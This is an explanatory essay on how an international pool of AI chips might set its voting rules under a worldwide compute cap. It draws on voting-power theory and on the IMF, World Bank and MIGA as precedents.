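# Voting rules for an international compute pool: contribution-weighted voting and one state, one vote

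## What a shared compute pool is and what its members would vote on

An international compute pool would be a stock of AI chips, or of time on them, that several states jointly control and divide among themselves. The idea accompanies proposals to limit AI. If governments capped the world's AI computing power, states with few chips could no longer catch up by buying more, but a pool could guarantee them a supply. Neither such a pool nor a worldwide cap exists. The pool's founders would have to choose a voting rule for a membership in which a few states supply nearly all the computing power and most of the others depend on them. International organisations have faced milder versions of this problem since at least the 1940s, and their records are the main evidence on the effects of each voting rule.

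### Compute, and why states might cap it

"Compute" is the processing capacity of AI chips, the specialised hardware developers use to train and run AI models. It can be counted in chips or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Because chips differ greatly in speed, researchers often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would do the same work.

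Governments can control compute more easily than they can control data or algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace this to four properties. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so whoever has them can stop others from using them. Their capacity is easy to measure. Very few companies can make them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

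The argument for a cap is that models have improved predictably as developers used more compute, so a ceiling on compute would slow the most advanced work. Governments could also check whether others were keeping to it. Sastry and colleagues say control over compute would make it possible to slow AI progress, redistribute it across countries or build a joint "megaproject", among other things, though they disagree among themselves about whether any of these is desirable. They also point out that a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and that central control over compute concentrates power in whoever exercises it.

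A cap without some redistribution would also freeze the current distribution of chips, preventing some states from building data centres they had planned. Those states would want something in return for signing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar bargain modelled on nuclear treaties, in which only states that accept international safeguards may import advanced chips. A pool would go further by providing the computing time itself, which would also help governments that cannot afford the chips.

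Some members of a pool, the contributors, might pledge a substantial share of the chips or the money, either by handing over machines or by reserving hours in data centres at home. A governing body would divide the hours. Dependent states are members that supply little or nothing and get most of their advanced compute from the pool. Their universities, ministries and firms would use the machines over the internet. Every few years the contributors would meet to pledge new resources in a round called a replenishment.

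Public discussion of compute pools has not gone far beyond the general idea. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Bella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House spoke of "resource-constrained countries" that might decide to pool compute, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). Wilkinson thought global consensus on governing AI was impossible at present and put more hope in smaller coalitions, but a coalition of states short of compute would have little to share.

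### Where the chips are

The best recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The estimate is based on customs records and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, includes the chips China makes for itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis, puts the US share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

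Other measures give a similar picture with different numbers:

- By the electrical capacity of the AI data centres that researchers could identify, the United States had 67% of the world total in 2024, or 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026).
- By the performance of known chip clusters, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China at 15%, with Germany, Japan and France marginal. The dataset behind such counts is thin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that it covers only 10–20% of world capacity, though its authors think the spread across countries broadly representative.

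China's share is the least certain of these figures, partly because customs records don't reliably capture smuggled goods. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. China's share also depends on the unit used. 何 reports that China has some 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips. If votes in a pool followed contributions, negotiators would fight over which unit to use, since counting chips would give China nearly twice the weight that counting processing capacity would.

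The poorest members have hardly any compute to measure. The nearest proxy is the Top500 list, which ranks the most powerful supercomputers of all kinds, not only those used for AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that 56 countries appear on the list and that the top four held 74% of its capacity in 2023. Well over a hundred states have no machine on it. Still, people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). They mostly use hardware located elsewhere.

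These figures all count chips by location, which doesn't determine who owns or uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also notes that most developers of the leading models rent the chips they use. A government usually wouldn't own the chips it promised to a pool, so it would first have to buy or lease them, or pass a law requiring their owners to set aside time on them.

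### The decisions a pool would take

Members would vote on at least six kinds of question, and the stakes differ so much that a voting rule that suits one may not suit another.

- Admitting members. Under a cap the supply is more or less fixed, so each new dependent state reduces what the others get. Dependent states already inside may be less welcoming than one would expect. If every member has an equal vote, each admission also shifts the majority a little further from the contributors.
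- Setting contributions. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, recommends that dues track the benefit each member gets. The International Maritime Organization does this by charging according to the tonnage of a member's merchant fleet. The principle fits a compute pool badly, since the members that benefit most would be those least able to pay. A workable formula would probably have to charge for the chips a state already has.
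- Dividing compute among states. This would be the pool's regular business, and for dependent states it is the reason to belong. A contributor that loses such a vote still has its own chips at home. A dependent state that loses may have to stop a hospital project or the training of a model in its own language.
- Buying more chips. A purchase commits the contributors' money, and under a cap the additional chips must come out of somebody's allowance. The sums could be large. Curl, working from the budgets of 20 existing organisations, puts an AI body that shares benefits at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that range assumes fairly cheap help, such as subsidised access to models.
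- Suspending a member. Curl counts the withdrawal of compute among the penalties available against members that do not pay. The penalty would be severe for a dependent state and nearly painless for a contributor, which may well have the machines on its own soil. Leniency is also possible: when Greece could not pay its dues to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, during the debt crisis of 2011, CERN suspended the fees and kept Greece in.
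- Changing the rules. Whoever can amend the founding agreement can remove every protection in it, including the voting rule itself.

Decisions about admissions and amendments would be rare, and delaying them would do little harm. Members would have to decide on allocation constantly, and delaying a request for compute amounts to refusing it, because unused chip-hours cannot be saved for later. A pool could therefore use different voting rules for the two kinds of decision. Most of the organisations that could serve as models require a larger majority for more serious matters.

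### Who votes, how the votes count and who holds the machines

Arguments about fairness in such bodies often mix questions that a treaty can settle separately. One is who votes. Each member state may have its own seat, or states may form constituencies, which are groups that share one seat on a smaller board. Some boards also give seats to charities or companies. Companies are an awkward case for a compute pool because they own so many of the chips.

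Members may have one vote each, or they may have weighted votes, which here depend on what they contribute. Some organisations soften the weighting with basic votes, an equal number given to every member. The treaty must also fix a threshold, the share of votes a decision needs to pass, and this can matter more than the weights. If votes followed the present distribution of compute, the United States would have 72 of 100 votes, China 10, and all other states, voting as a bloc, 18. With a threshold of just over half, the United States would decide everything, and the other 28 votes would never change a result. With a threshold of 75, the United States would keep a veto, the ability to stop any decision by itself, but it would need either China or the bloc to pass one. China and the bloc would then have the same voting power, meaning how often a member's vote changes the outcome, despite having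 different numbers of votes.

Voting rights are separate from physical possession of the machines. A treaty can give every member an equal vote over chips that are located in two or three countries, but the governments of those countries could still switch them off. A cap on compute is enforceable because whoever has a chip can shut others out, and a host country that has lost a vote could shut out the other members in the same way.

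CERN gives each member state one vote regardless of how much it pays, and Curl suggests that an AI organisation might do the same to give developing countries more of a say. But CERN's members are mostly prosperous European states that use a common laboratory, and the gap between its largest and smallest contributors is far smaller than the gap between the United States and a country with no AI data centre.

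### Four models and three tests

Most plausible voting rules for the pool resemble one of four existing arrangements. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it must pay in. The World Bank similarly ties votes to shareholdings. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, can require a double majority for contested decisions, one counted by states and the other by contributions. The Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, divides the voting seats on its board between a donor group and a group that includes recipient countries, and a decision needs support in both. The United Nations General Assembly uses one state, one vote, so the largest contributor has the same voting power as the smallest.

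Three tests can be used to compare these voting rules for a compute pool. The first is whether contributors would join and stay. That depends on their outside option, which is what a state can get by leaving the organisation or never joining it. The biggest holders of chips have a very good outside option. Curl argues, about AI bodies in general, that a country that can write export controls with a few allies has little reason to defer to an international organisation. A cap would change that incentive only if it also bound states outside the pool.

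One test is whether dependent states would be protected. Their alternatives to the pool are poor and would be worse under a cap. A seat and a vote do not protect them if contributors can cut the supply, or change the formula for dividing it, without the consent of at least some of the states that depend on it. The test also covers delivery after the vote, since even a generous allocation does not help a state that never receives the chips.

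The last test is whether the body could decide in time. Every veto that protects some members gives others a way to block decisions, so this test will often conflict with the other two. AI also changes faster than most of what international organisations manage. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of compute added each quarter is doubling every nine months, which means more than a sixfold rise in two years. A cap would slow that growth, but owners would still replace old chips with better ones, so a table of national shares that took two years to negotiate could be out of date by the time it came into force.

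## What theory predicts about voting rules among unequal states

A rule that lets members block harmful decisions also lets them block useful ones. The standard analysis of this trade-off comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They consider a person who chooses a group's voting threshold before anyone knows which questions will come up, and who expects two kinds of cost from any threshold. External costs are the person's losses from decisions that others pass. These shrink as the threshold rises and vanish under unanimity, when nothing passes without the person's own vote. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they grow with the number of members who must agree. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs, and a simple majority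 has no special status in this analysis.

Decision costs rise slowly at first, then steeply, as more members have to agree. When a proposal needs only half the members, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much. Near unanimity, nobody is replaceable, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where any 20% of nearby property owners can block a zoning change. A stubborn neighbour there will usually accept a reasonable offer, because he can't be sure of finding enough others to object with him. If the change needed everybody's consent, he could demand nearly its whole value.

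The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes apply the argument to organizations of states in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014). They find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and still protects members, and less to the behaviour of great powers. In their terms, a higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted.

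Raising the threshold for passing a proposal can greatly reduce a body's capacity to act. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, counted the possible groupings of IMF members that have enough votes to pass a proposal. About half of all groupings do at a threshold of 50%, but only a fifth do at 60%. Real members negotiate until they have the votes, so these figures don't forecast how often proposals would pass, but they show how quickly the number of groupings able to pass one falls as the threshold rises.

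### Why differences between members make the problem worse

*The Costs of Decision-Making* gives reasons to doubt that a group of very different states would settle for a middling threshold. Members who know little about one another's limits bargain harder, so agreement takes more time and effort at every threshold. They also have more to fear from losing a vote, so they insist on near-unanimity even though it is too hard to reach. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such a group should do fewer things collectively. A compute pool could follow that advice by writing most of the formula for dividing chip-hours into its treaty and voting only on the exceptions.

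When a rule requires near-unanimity, members can hold out for concessions because no one else's votes can replace theirs. A member with 72 of 100 votes can do this at any majority threshold, so the others must always accept its terms to pass anything.

States must also comply with the votes they lose. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, study bodies that have no outside power to enforce a vote. In one example, a joint project brings each of two states a benefit of 1, but costs one of them 0.5 and the other 1.2. Together they gain 0.3, while the second state loses 0.2. It will go along only if it expects later projects to make up for the loss. Majority rule can therefore survive among states that are patient, hold votes often and usually want similar things. Where those conditions fail, the best rule the members can sustain is unanimity. Side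 payments help, since 0.2 from the first state would cover the second state's loss, but they can't sustain majority rule when members care little about the future. In the model, some organisations do best with unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority rule for the rest.

Posner and Sykes reach similar predictions, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note. They expect lower voting thresholds among similar states and among richer ones, which can more easily wait for a later win to make up for a loss today. Both predictions suggest a high threshold for a pool that mixes rich contributors with poor dependent states.

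These models only partly fit a compute pool. Maggi and Morelli assume that members start out alike and that a project fails unless everyone takes part. In a pool, a contributor that loses a vote can refuse to release its chips, while a dependent state that loses has little to withhold, so compliance is mainly a problem with contributors. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* also assumes no enforcement, but it allows members' preferences to differ systematically and finds that unequal voting weights can be efficient when states are patient. The inequality in that model, however, comes from members' preferences rather than their contributions.

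Buchanan and Tullock warn against applying their theory where one group already has a clear advantage when the rules are written. In the theory, people accept a fair rule because they can't tell whether they will usually win or lose. The United States would know in advance that it would be a contributor. The two costs in the theory would still exist, but the founding states would choose a rule by bargaining, and the result would depend on what each could do without the others.

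### The participation condition

A state joins an organisation voluntarily only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside, which economists call the participation condition. The voting rule affects the value of membership because it determines which decisions the state will have to accept later.

A large contributor has a high O because it can run its own chips and sell time on them to friendly states. It would join a pool for other benefits, such as getting more states to accept the cap, but would forgo them if membership were too burdensome. Linking votes to payment is one way to raise V. Petróczy summarises a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries put more into the IMF when contributions bring votes, because the votes give them more control over how the money is used.

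*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models the position of dependent states. It divides members into a core that can win votes and a weak group that can't. After the organisation has formed, the core may change its policies at the weak group's expense. Suppose a weak state gains 10 from the original policies and would lose 4 by breaking away without a legal right to do so. The core can then pass changes that reduce the state's benefit by up to 14, because the state will accept a net loss of up to 4 rather than leave. A state that foresees this won't join. A free right of exit limits the reduction to 10, which leaves the state no worse off than before it joined. A veto lets it keep the full 10. When the organisation's benefits are large, the core prefers to offer a right of exit, but weak states prefer a veto.

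In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler and colleagues quote an adviser to the US State Department who reasoned in much this way about the founding of the IMF in 1944. The adviser wrote that small nations could withdraw if the Fund neglected their interests, and that knowing this would restrain the larger ones from using their votes too freely.

An exit clause would protect a dependent state much less in a compute pool than in the model, where a state that leaves returns to its position before the organisation existed. Under a worldwide cap, a state that left could no longer buy the chips it might have bought before. If that made it 6 worse off than it was originally, the core could impose losses of up to 16 before the state left. The state would even join on those terms if the cap applied whether or not it joined, because the participation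 condition guarantees only that membership is no worse than the alternative, and the cap makes the alternative worse. Dependent states would therefore do better to negotiate the pool's voting rule before they accept the cap.

Their leverage at that point could be considerable, because a cap works poorly if many states stay out and developers can move to them. The model includes a term for what a departing state gains, and the others lose, when it drops a commitment that they still keep. If the state gained 6 this way and lost 4 by leaving, the core would have to make it at least 2 better off than before, even if it had neither a veto nor a right of exit. Only states that could obtain chips outside the cap would have this leverage, and the contributors would try to prevent them from doing so.

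Legitimacy gives weaker states a second source of influence, because powerful states often want an arrangement that looks international. One example is Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control for the good publicity of an international body. Without unanimity, certain major decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members, which in practice required some European support. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for several of these decisions. The United States could reach that without Europe, so European members could only delay those decisions.

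Some dependent states would also have things that data centres need, such as building sites, cheap electricity or minerals. These could win them good terms but not necessarily good voting rules, because a state with spare hydropower may get more from a private deal with one contributor than from defending the rights of all dependent states. Withholding consent to the cap is useful mainly when many states do it together, because the contributors can usually do without any single small country.

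Equal votes would reverse the roles in the model, making the dependent members the core. Daßler and colleagues point out that materially weak states can exploit rich ones when they form a majority and decide how to spend money that the rich have paid in. Contributors that kept their chips at home could leave easily, so the majority couldn't take much from them. If their chips were at a neutral site, they would lose far more by leaving, so they would presumably demand more votes or a veto before agreeing to move them. For a contributor, holding the chips is a partial substitute for holding votes, and a treaty that required it to give up both would probably fail the participation condition.

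### How to measure voting power

A state's share of votes can be a poor guide to its influence, although negotiators tend to argue about shares. Between 1958 and 1972, the council of the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority required 12 votes. Luxembourg had no voting power in those 14 years. Leech and Leech (2009) explain in *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance* that its vote could matter only if the other members' votes totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

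The most common measure of such power is the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in the 1960s. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every possible coalition, meaning every group of members that might vote yes. With n members there are 2ⁿ, including the empty one.
2. Pick out the winning coalitions, those with enough votes to reach the threshold.
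3. In each winning coalition, find the members whose departure would make it lose. Each such case is a "swing" for that member.
4. Divide each member's swings by the total number of swings. The result is the member's share of voting power.

In a pool where A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass, the winning coalitions are A with B (99 votes), A with C (51) and all three (100). A member has a swing in each winning coalition that would lose without it. A is needed in all three coalitions, so it has three swings. B has one swing, in the first coalition, and C has one, in the second. Neither is needed in the full coalition, because A can win with either of them. A therefore has three of the five swings, or 60% of the power, while B and C have 20% each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

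The same votes give quite different results at other thresholds:

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions, out of 8 | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 52 to 99 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 51 to 52 votes leaves C with no power. A small state that negotiated hard over its votes but ignored the threshold could also end up with no power, as Luxembourg did.

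Percentages of power can also mislead. Penrose's original version divides a member's swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members can vote (4 here), which gives the chance that the member's vote decides the outcome. Moving from a threshold of 51 to unanimity raises C's share of power from 20% to 33% because A loses power, but C's chance of deciding the outcome stays at one in four, and C is no more able to get anything passed.

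The same effect occurs at the IMF. Petróczy calculates that the United States, with 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, has 23.26% of the power, as measured by a voting power index, when the threshold is 50%. At 85%, the threshold for the most important decisions, its share drops to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's. Yet only the United States can block such a decision by itself. The index is a poor guide to who can veto at high thresholds because a random coalition hardly ever exceeds 85% by enough to pass without Japan.

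The calculation assumes that every coalition is equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin to decide its vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, the chance of one vote deciding an election would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so it is much smaller in large electorates than the index implies.

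The economist Max Albert went further and argued that political scientists could ignore power indices because the indices make no testable predictions. List (2003) replied in *The voting power approach* that the indices are a theory of measurement, describing what a rule makes possible before anyone knows who will side with whom. That is useful when negotiators are writing a treaty that should outlast present alliances, but they should also consider which states are likely to vote together. If B and C in the example always vote together, they have 50 votes against A's 50. Neither side can then reach 51 alone, so each has half the power. Dependent states in a pool would have obvious reasons to vote as a bloc, so a calculation that assumes they vote independently could badly understate their joint influence.

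### Which rule would be fair

Of the four competing principles, the oldest in international law is that states are legally equal, so each should have one vote. A cap would restrict every state's freedom, and equal votes would recognise that each had agreed to it. One objection is that states differ so much in size that a majority of them can represent a small fraction of the world's people. Equal votes also do not produce equal influence. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003), a study of bargaining in the world trade system, finds that powerful states sometimes use pressure from outside the rules to get lopsided results by consensus. Defenders of equal votes can argue that if strong states already have this informal influence, giving them extra votes counts their strength twice. This seems the best case for equal votes in a pool, where the contributors would also have the machines.

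A voting rule could treat people, rather than states, as equals. Leech and Leech argue that each country's votes should then be proportional to the square root of its population, not to the population itself. In their idealised model, the citizens of each country decide by majority how their government will vote. A citizen of a larger country has less chance of swinging that decision, but the chance falls only with the square root of the population, so the country's power should rise at the same rate to give citizens everywhere equal influence. A country with 100 times as many people as another would get about ten times as many votes. This argument assumes that citizens vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. If the chance instead falls in proportion to population, as Gelman and colleagues found, the larger country should get about 100 times as many votes.

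A more basic problem is that many governments don't act on their citizens' wishes, so votes based on population might only strengthen the rulers of large countries. Supporters can answer that population is still a fair, if rough, measure of how many people need their hospitals and universities to have compute. That supports dividing the pool's compute hours by population, which a treaty could do without dividing votes the same way. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would be unlikely to accept population-based votes anyway.

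Contributors will prefer votes in proportion to what they pay. A common argument at the IMF is that creditors should be able to outvote debtors. Buchanan and Tullock give a better reason with the example of a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street and all taxpayers share the bill. The town repairs its roads too much, because whoever orders a repair bears only part of the cost. Dependent states voting on chip purchases would be tempted to buy too much for the same reason. One objection to weighting votes by payment is that payment mostly reflects wealth, and part of the contributors' advantage would come from a cap that stopped others from catching up. Weighted votes can also exaggerate the differences they are supposed to reflect, as the American share of power at the IMF shows.

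The argument that those who pay should have more say is convincing for decisions about how much compute contributors must supply, but weaker once they have supplied it. A contributor needs protection against an unlimited bill, which a veto over new purchases would provide. It does not obviously need control over whether a fixed stock of compute hours goes to Kenya or Peru.

The remaining principle gives more say to those whom a decision affects most. Posner and Weyl (2015) complain in *Voting Squared* that ordinary majority voting ignores how much people care, so a nearly indifferent majority can do serious harm to a minority. Dependent states could use this argument to seek more say over allocation, where they have the most to lose. But every state will claim to be deeply affected. One proposed remedy, which Posner and Sykes also discuss, is quadratic voting, where members buy votes on each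 question at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. Two votes cost four units and three cost nine, so exaggeration becomes expensive. Rich states would have an advantage if the units were money, but a pool could give every member the same number of credits. Posner and Sykes think the system may be too unusual for international bodies to adopt soon.

A treaty can avoid measuring each state's interest by requiring separate approval from different groups. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe one such rule, which they call voting by count and account. It requires both a majority of members and a majority of financial contributions. They found it in a legal decision from a seventeenth-century Jewish community in Moravia. The rule combines sovereign equality with a say for contributors, and neither side can act without the other. It suits a body with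 several large contributors better than a body with one dominant contributor. If one state supplied 72% of a pool's compute, its vote alone would decide the majority by contribution, so every decision would need that state's consent as well as a majority of states.

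## The record of quota voting at the IMF and World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank have tied votes to money since the 1940s. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in each, compared with the 72% it would have in a pool that weighted votes by compute. Both institutions are therefore examples of weighted voting in which the largest contributor cannot pass anything by itself, and in which members' economies have changed much faster than their votes.

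### One figure for payment, votes and borrowing

The IMF states each member's quota in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset whose value follows a basket of major currencies. The *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (IMF, 2026) lists several functions of the quota. The quota determines how much a member must pay in and its share of any new SDRs the Fund issues to all members. It also determines the member's voting power, together with basic votes, and guides decisions on how much the member may borrow.

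Ethiopia, for example, has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs, about 0.06% of the total, and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, which gives Ethiopia 3,007 votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The basic votes raise Ethiopia's share of all votes to 0.09% but don't change its share of new SDRs. Ethiopia would get about $63 million of an issue worth $100 billion, and the United States would get more than $17 billion.

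Tying how much members can borrow to how much they pay in makes sense if any member might need a loan one day, as in a credit union, but rich members now seldom borrow from the Fund. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) point out that the countries most likely to need its loans have small quotas and little influence. The Fund partly addresses this by lending beyond its normal limits in exceptional cases. Colodenco and colleagues suggest that members consider separating votes from access to money altogether.

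A compute pool would have to separate each state's share of compute hours from its contribution from the start. If the pool allocated compute hours in proportion to contributions, as the IMF allocates new special drawing rights in proportion to quotas, most of the compute would go back to the states that had supplied it.

### The 2008 formula

The Fund's members agreed on the present quota formula in 2008. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, give it as follows:

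calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total:

- GDP is a three-year average. Market exchange rates supply 60% of the figure and purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, supplies 40%.
- Openness is the five-year average of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, mainly for trade.
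- Variability is how far current receipts and net capital flows stray from their trend over 13 years. It is a rough measure of how exposed a country is to the kind of crisis that leads to an IMF loan.
- Reserves are the country's official reserves, averaged over 12 months.

Suppose a country has 2% of world GDP at market rates and 4% at PPP. Its blended GDP share is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.8%. If it also has 1% of the world's openness, 1% of its variability and 4% of its reserves, the sum in brackets is 2.05%. The exponent of 0.95 then narrows the differences between countries, so a country whose sum is 100 times another's gets about 79 times the quota share. A final rescaling makes the shares add up to 100%.

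The choice of variables is contentious. Colodenco and colleagues argue that market exchange rates undervalue developing economies, and that the openness measure benefits rich countries by counting some cross-border flows twice. Variability is also a flawed measure of need because it is an amount of money, so a very large economy can score high even if its fluctuations are mild for its size. A compute formula that measured need as total demand for compute would have the same problem, since the states with the most demand already have the most chips. Unmet demand per person would be a better measure, though governments would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

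The formula only guides the negotiations over actual quotas. Members also normally apply it just to new quotas and leave the old ones unchanged, so even a generous application would move actual shares only part of the way to those the formula gives.

### Which members can block which decisions

The Fund's highest body is its Board of Governors, on which each of the 191 members has one governor. It meets once a year and delegates most business to an Executive Board of 25 directors. The largest members each have their own director. The others are grouped into constituencies that each share a director, who must cast all of the constituency's votes as a block, even if its members disagree. Directors usually decide by consensus, but they know what the result of a vote would be.

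Most decisions, including most loans, need a majority of the votes cast. The Fund's Articles of Agreement require 70% or 85% of all votes for certain others:

| Votes needed | Examples | Votes needed to block | United States (16.5%) | Emerging and developing economies together (about 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Most loans | Half | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 70% of all votes | Interest charged to borrowers; suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% | Cannot block | Can block |
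| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas; issuing SDRs; amending the Articles; expelling a member | More than 15% | Can block | Can block |

The United States can block any IMF decision that requires 85% of the votes, because the other 190 members together have only 83.5%. No other member can do this alone. Japan has 6.14% and China 6.08%, so they could not block such a decision even together. European countries have enough votes to do so as a group.

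Emerging and developing economies could also block any change that needs 85% of the votes. Together they have about 40%, and countries holding less than half of that share would be enough. High thresholds have therefore given the borrowers a good defence against changes to the rules, but they cannot pass anything without the support of some rich members. An amendment to the Articles also needs the consent of three-fifths of the members, counted by state. In theory this stops a few large economies from rewriting the treaty, although the 85% requirement already makes that very hard.

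The American veto does not cover ordinary loans, which is one reason the Fund can function with it. Researchers have used statistics to study whether large shareholders steer lending informally. The Fund can also move fast within its existing rules, as it did in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, when it approved emergency loans to dozens of countries.

### Votes at the World Bank

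The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends mostly to middle-income countries. Each member has one vote for each share of capital it holds, plus basic votes. Members pay in only a small part of this capital, so their votes depend more on what they have promised to pay than on what they have paid. The Bank can call for the rest if it cannot repay its bondholders, but it has never had to.

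A compute pool could treat chips the same way, giving votes for machines that a contributor keeps at home but promises to release on request. That would make joining easier. But bond investors trust states' promises to the Bank because those states can raise the money, whereas a state asked to release its chips during a shortage would need them itself.

An increase in the IBRD's capital needs three-quarters of the votes, so the United States cannot block one alone. An amendment to the IBRD's Articles needs 85%, up from 80% before 1989. The members raised the threshold because the American share was falling below 20%, and the change let the United States keep its veto over amendments with a smaller share. Anyone negotiating a pool's treaty should expect a large contributor to accept a smaller share of votes more readily than the loss of a veto, and should check both its share and the threshold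 before counting the smaller share as a concession.

The Bank reviews its shareholdings every five years. The review that led to its 2018 capital increase used a formula that weighted GDP at 80% and contributions to the Bank's fund for poor countries at 20%, so governments could gain IBRD votes by contributing to the fund. China's share of IBRD votes rose from about 4.5% to 5.7% under the 2018 package, while the American share stayed just under 16%. China remained the third-largest shareholder, behind the United States and Japan.

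The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for poor countries, gives grants and cheap loans. Its members get some votes for belonging and others for the money they provide, most of it at replenishments held every three years. Developing countries have more than 40% of the votes even though they supply little of the money. The United States has about a tenth, which is too few to veto amendments because they need only 80% of the votes to pass.

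Donors have seemed fairly unconcerned about this, probably because they have another source of influence. Each replenishment runs out, and a donor that dislikes how IDA uses its money can pledge less next time. A compute pool with regular replenishments would give contributors the same leverage under any voting rule, and chips wear out in even less time than the interval between IDA's rounds.

### Ways to soften the weighting

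Basic votes, which every member receives in equal number, are the simplest way to limit the weight of quotas, but their share of the total shrinks if their number stays fixed while quotas grow. At the IMF's founding, they made up about 11% of all votes. The Articles gave each member 250 basic votes, and that number stayed the same through repeated quota increases, so by the 2000s their share had fallen to around 2%. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled them and fixed their share at about 5.5% of all votes.

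A compute pool could repeat six decades of that decline within two years. Suppose its treaty gave 100 members ten basic votes each, 1,000 in all, and gave contributors another 9,000 votes for their chips. Basic votes would be 10% of the total. If the pool's capacity grew sixfold in two years and the contributors' votes grew with it, basic votes would fall below 2%. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define basic votes as a fixed percentage of all votes.

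Even a larger allocation of basic votes would do little for small members. At the Fund, basic votes give 70 small members together only about 2% of all votes. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques consider restoring basic votes to their original 11% of the total, and calculate that they could rise to 14.3% before the United States lost its veto. At 11%, Ethiopia's share of all votes would rise from 0.09% to about 0.11%. The change would help developing countries as a group, but China would lose voting share and would want something in return.

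The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures investors against political risks such as expropriation. Its founders wanted capital-exporting and developing countries to have equal voting power as groups. Its 1985 convention gave each member 177 membership votes plus one vote per share. The founders chose 177 so that the two groups would have equal totals if every eligible state joined. Later adjustments to these "parity votes" have served the same purpose. Within each group, members with more shares still have more votes.

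The convention also protects the investors. The most important decisions need two-thirds of all votes, and the members voting for them must hold at least 55% of the shares. Without the share requirement, the developing countries could reach two-thirds with the help of a few small rich members that put in little capital.

MIGA's arrangement depends on a list, attached to its convention, that assigns each country to a group. A similar list for compute could quickly go out of date. A Gulf state that began as a dependent member might build enough data centres in a few years to have a contributor's interests, while its votes still counted towards the dependent states' half. The treaty would need a test for moving states between groups, and states close to the threshold would dispute it.

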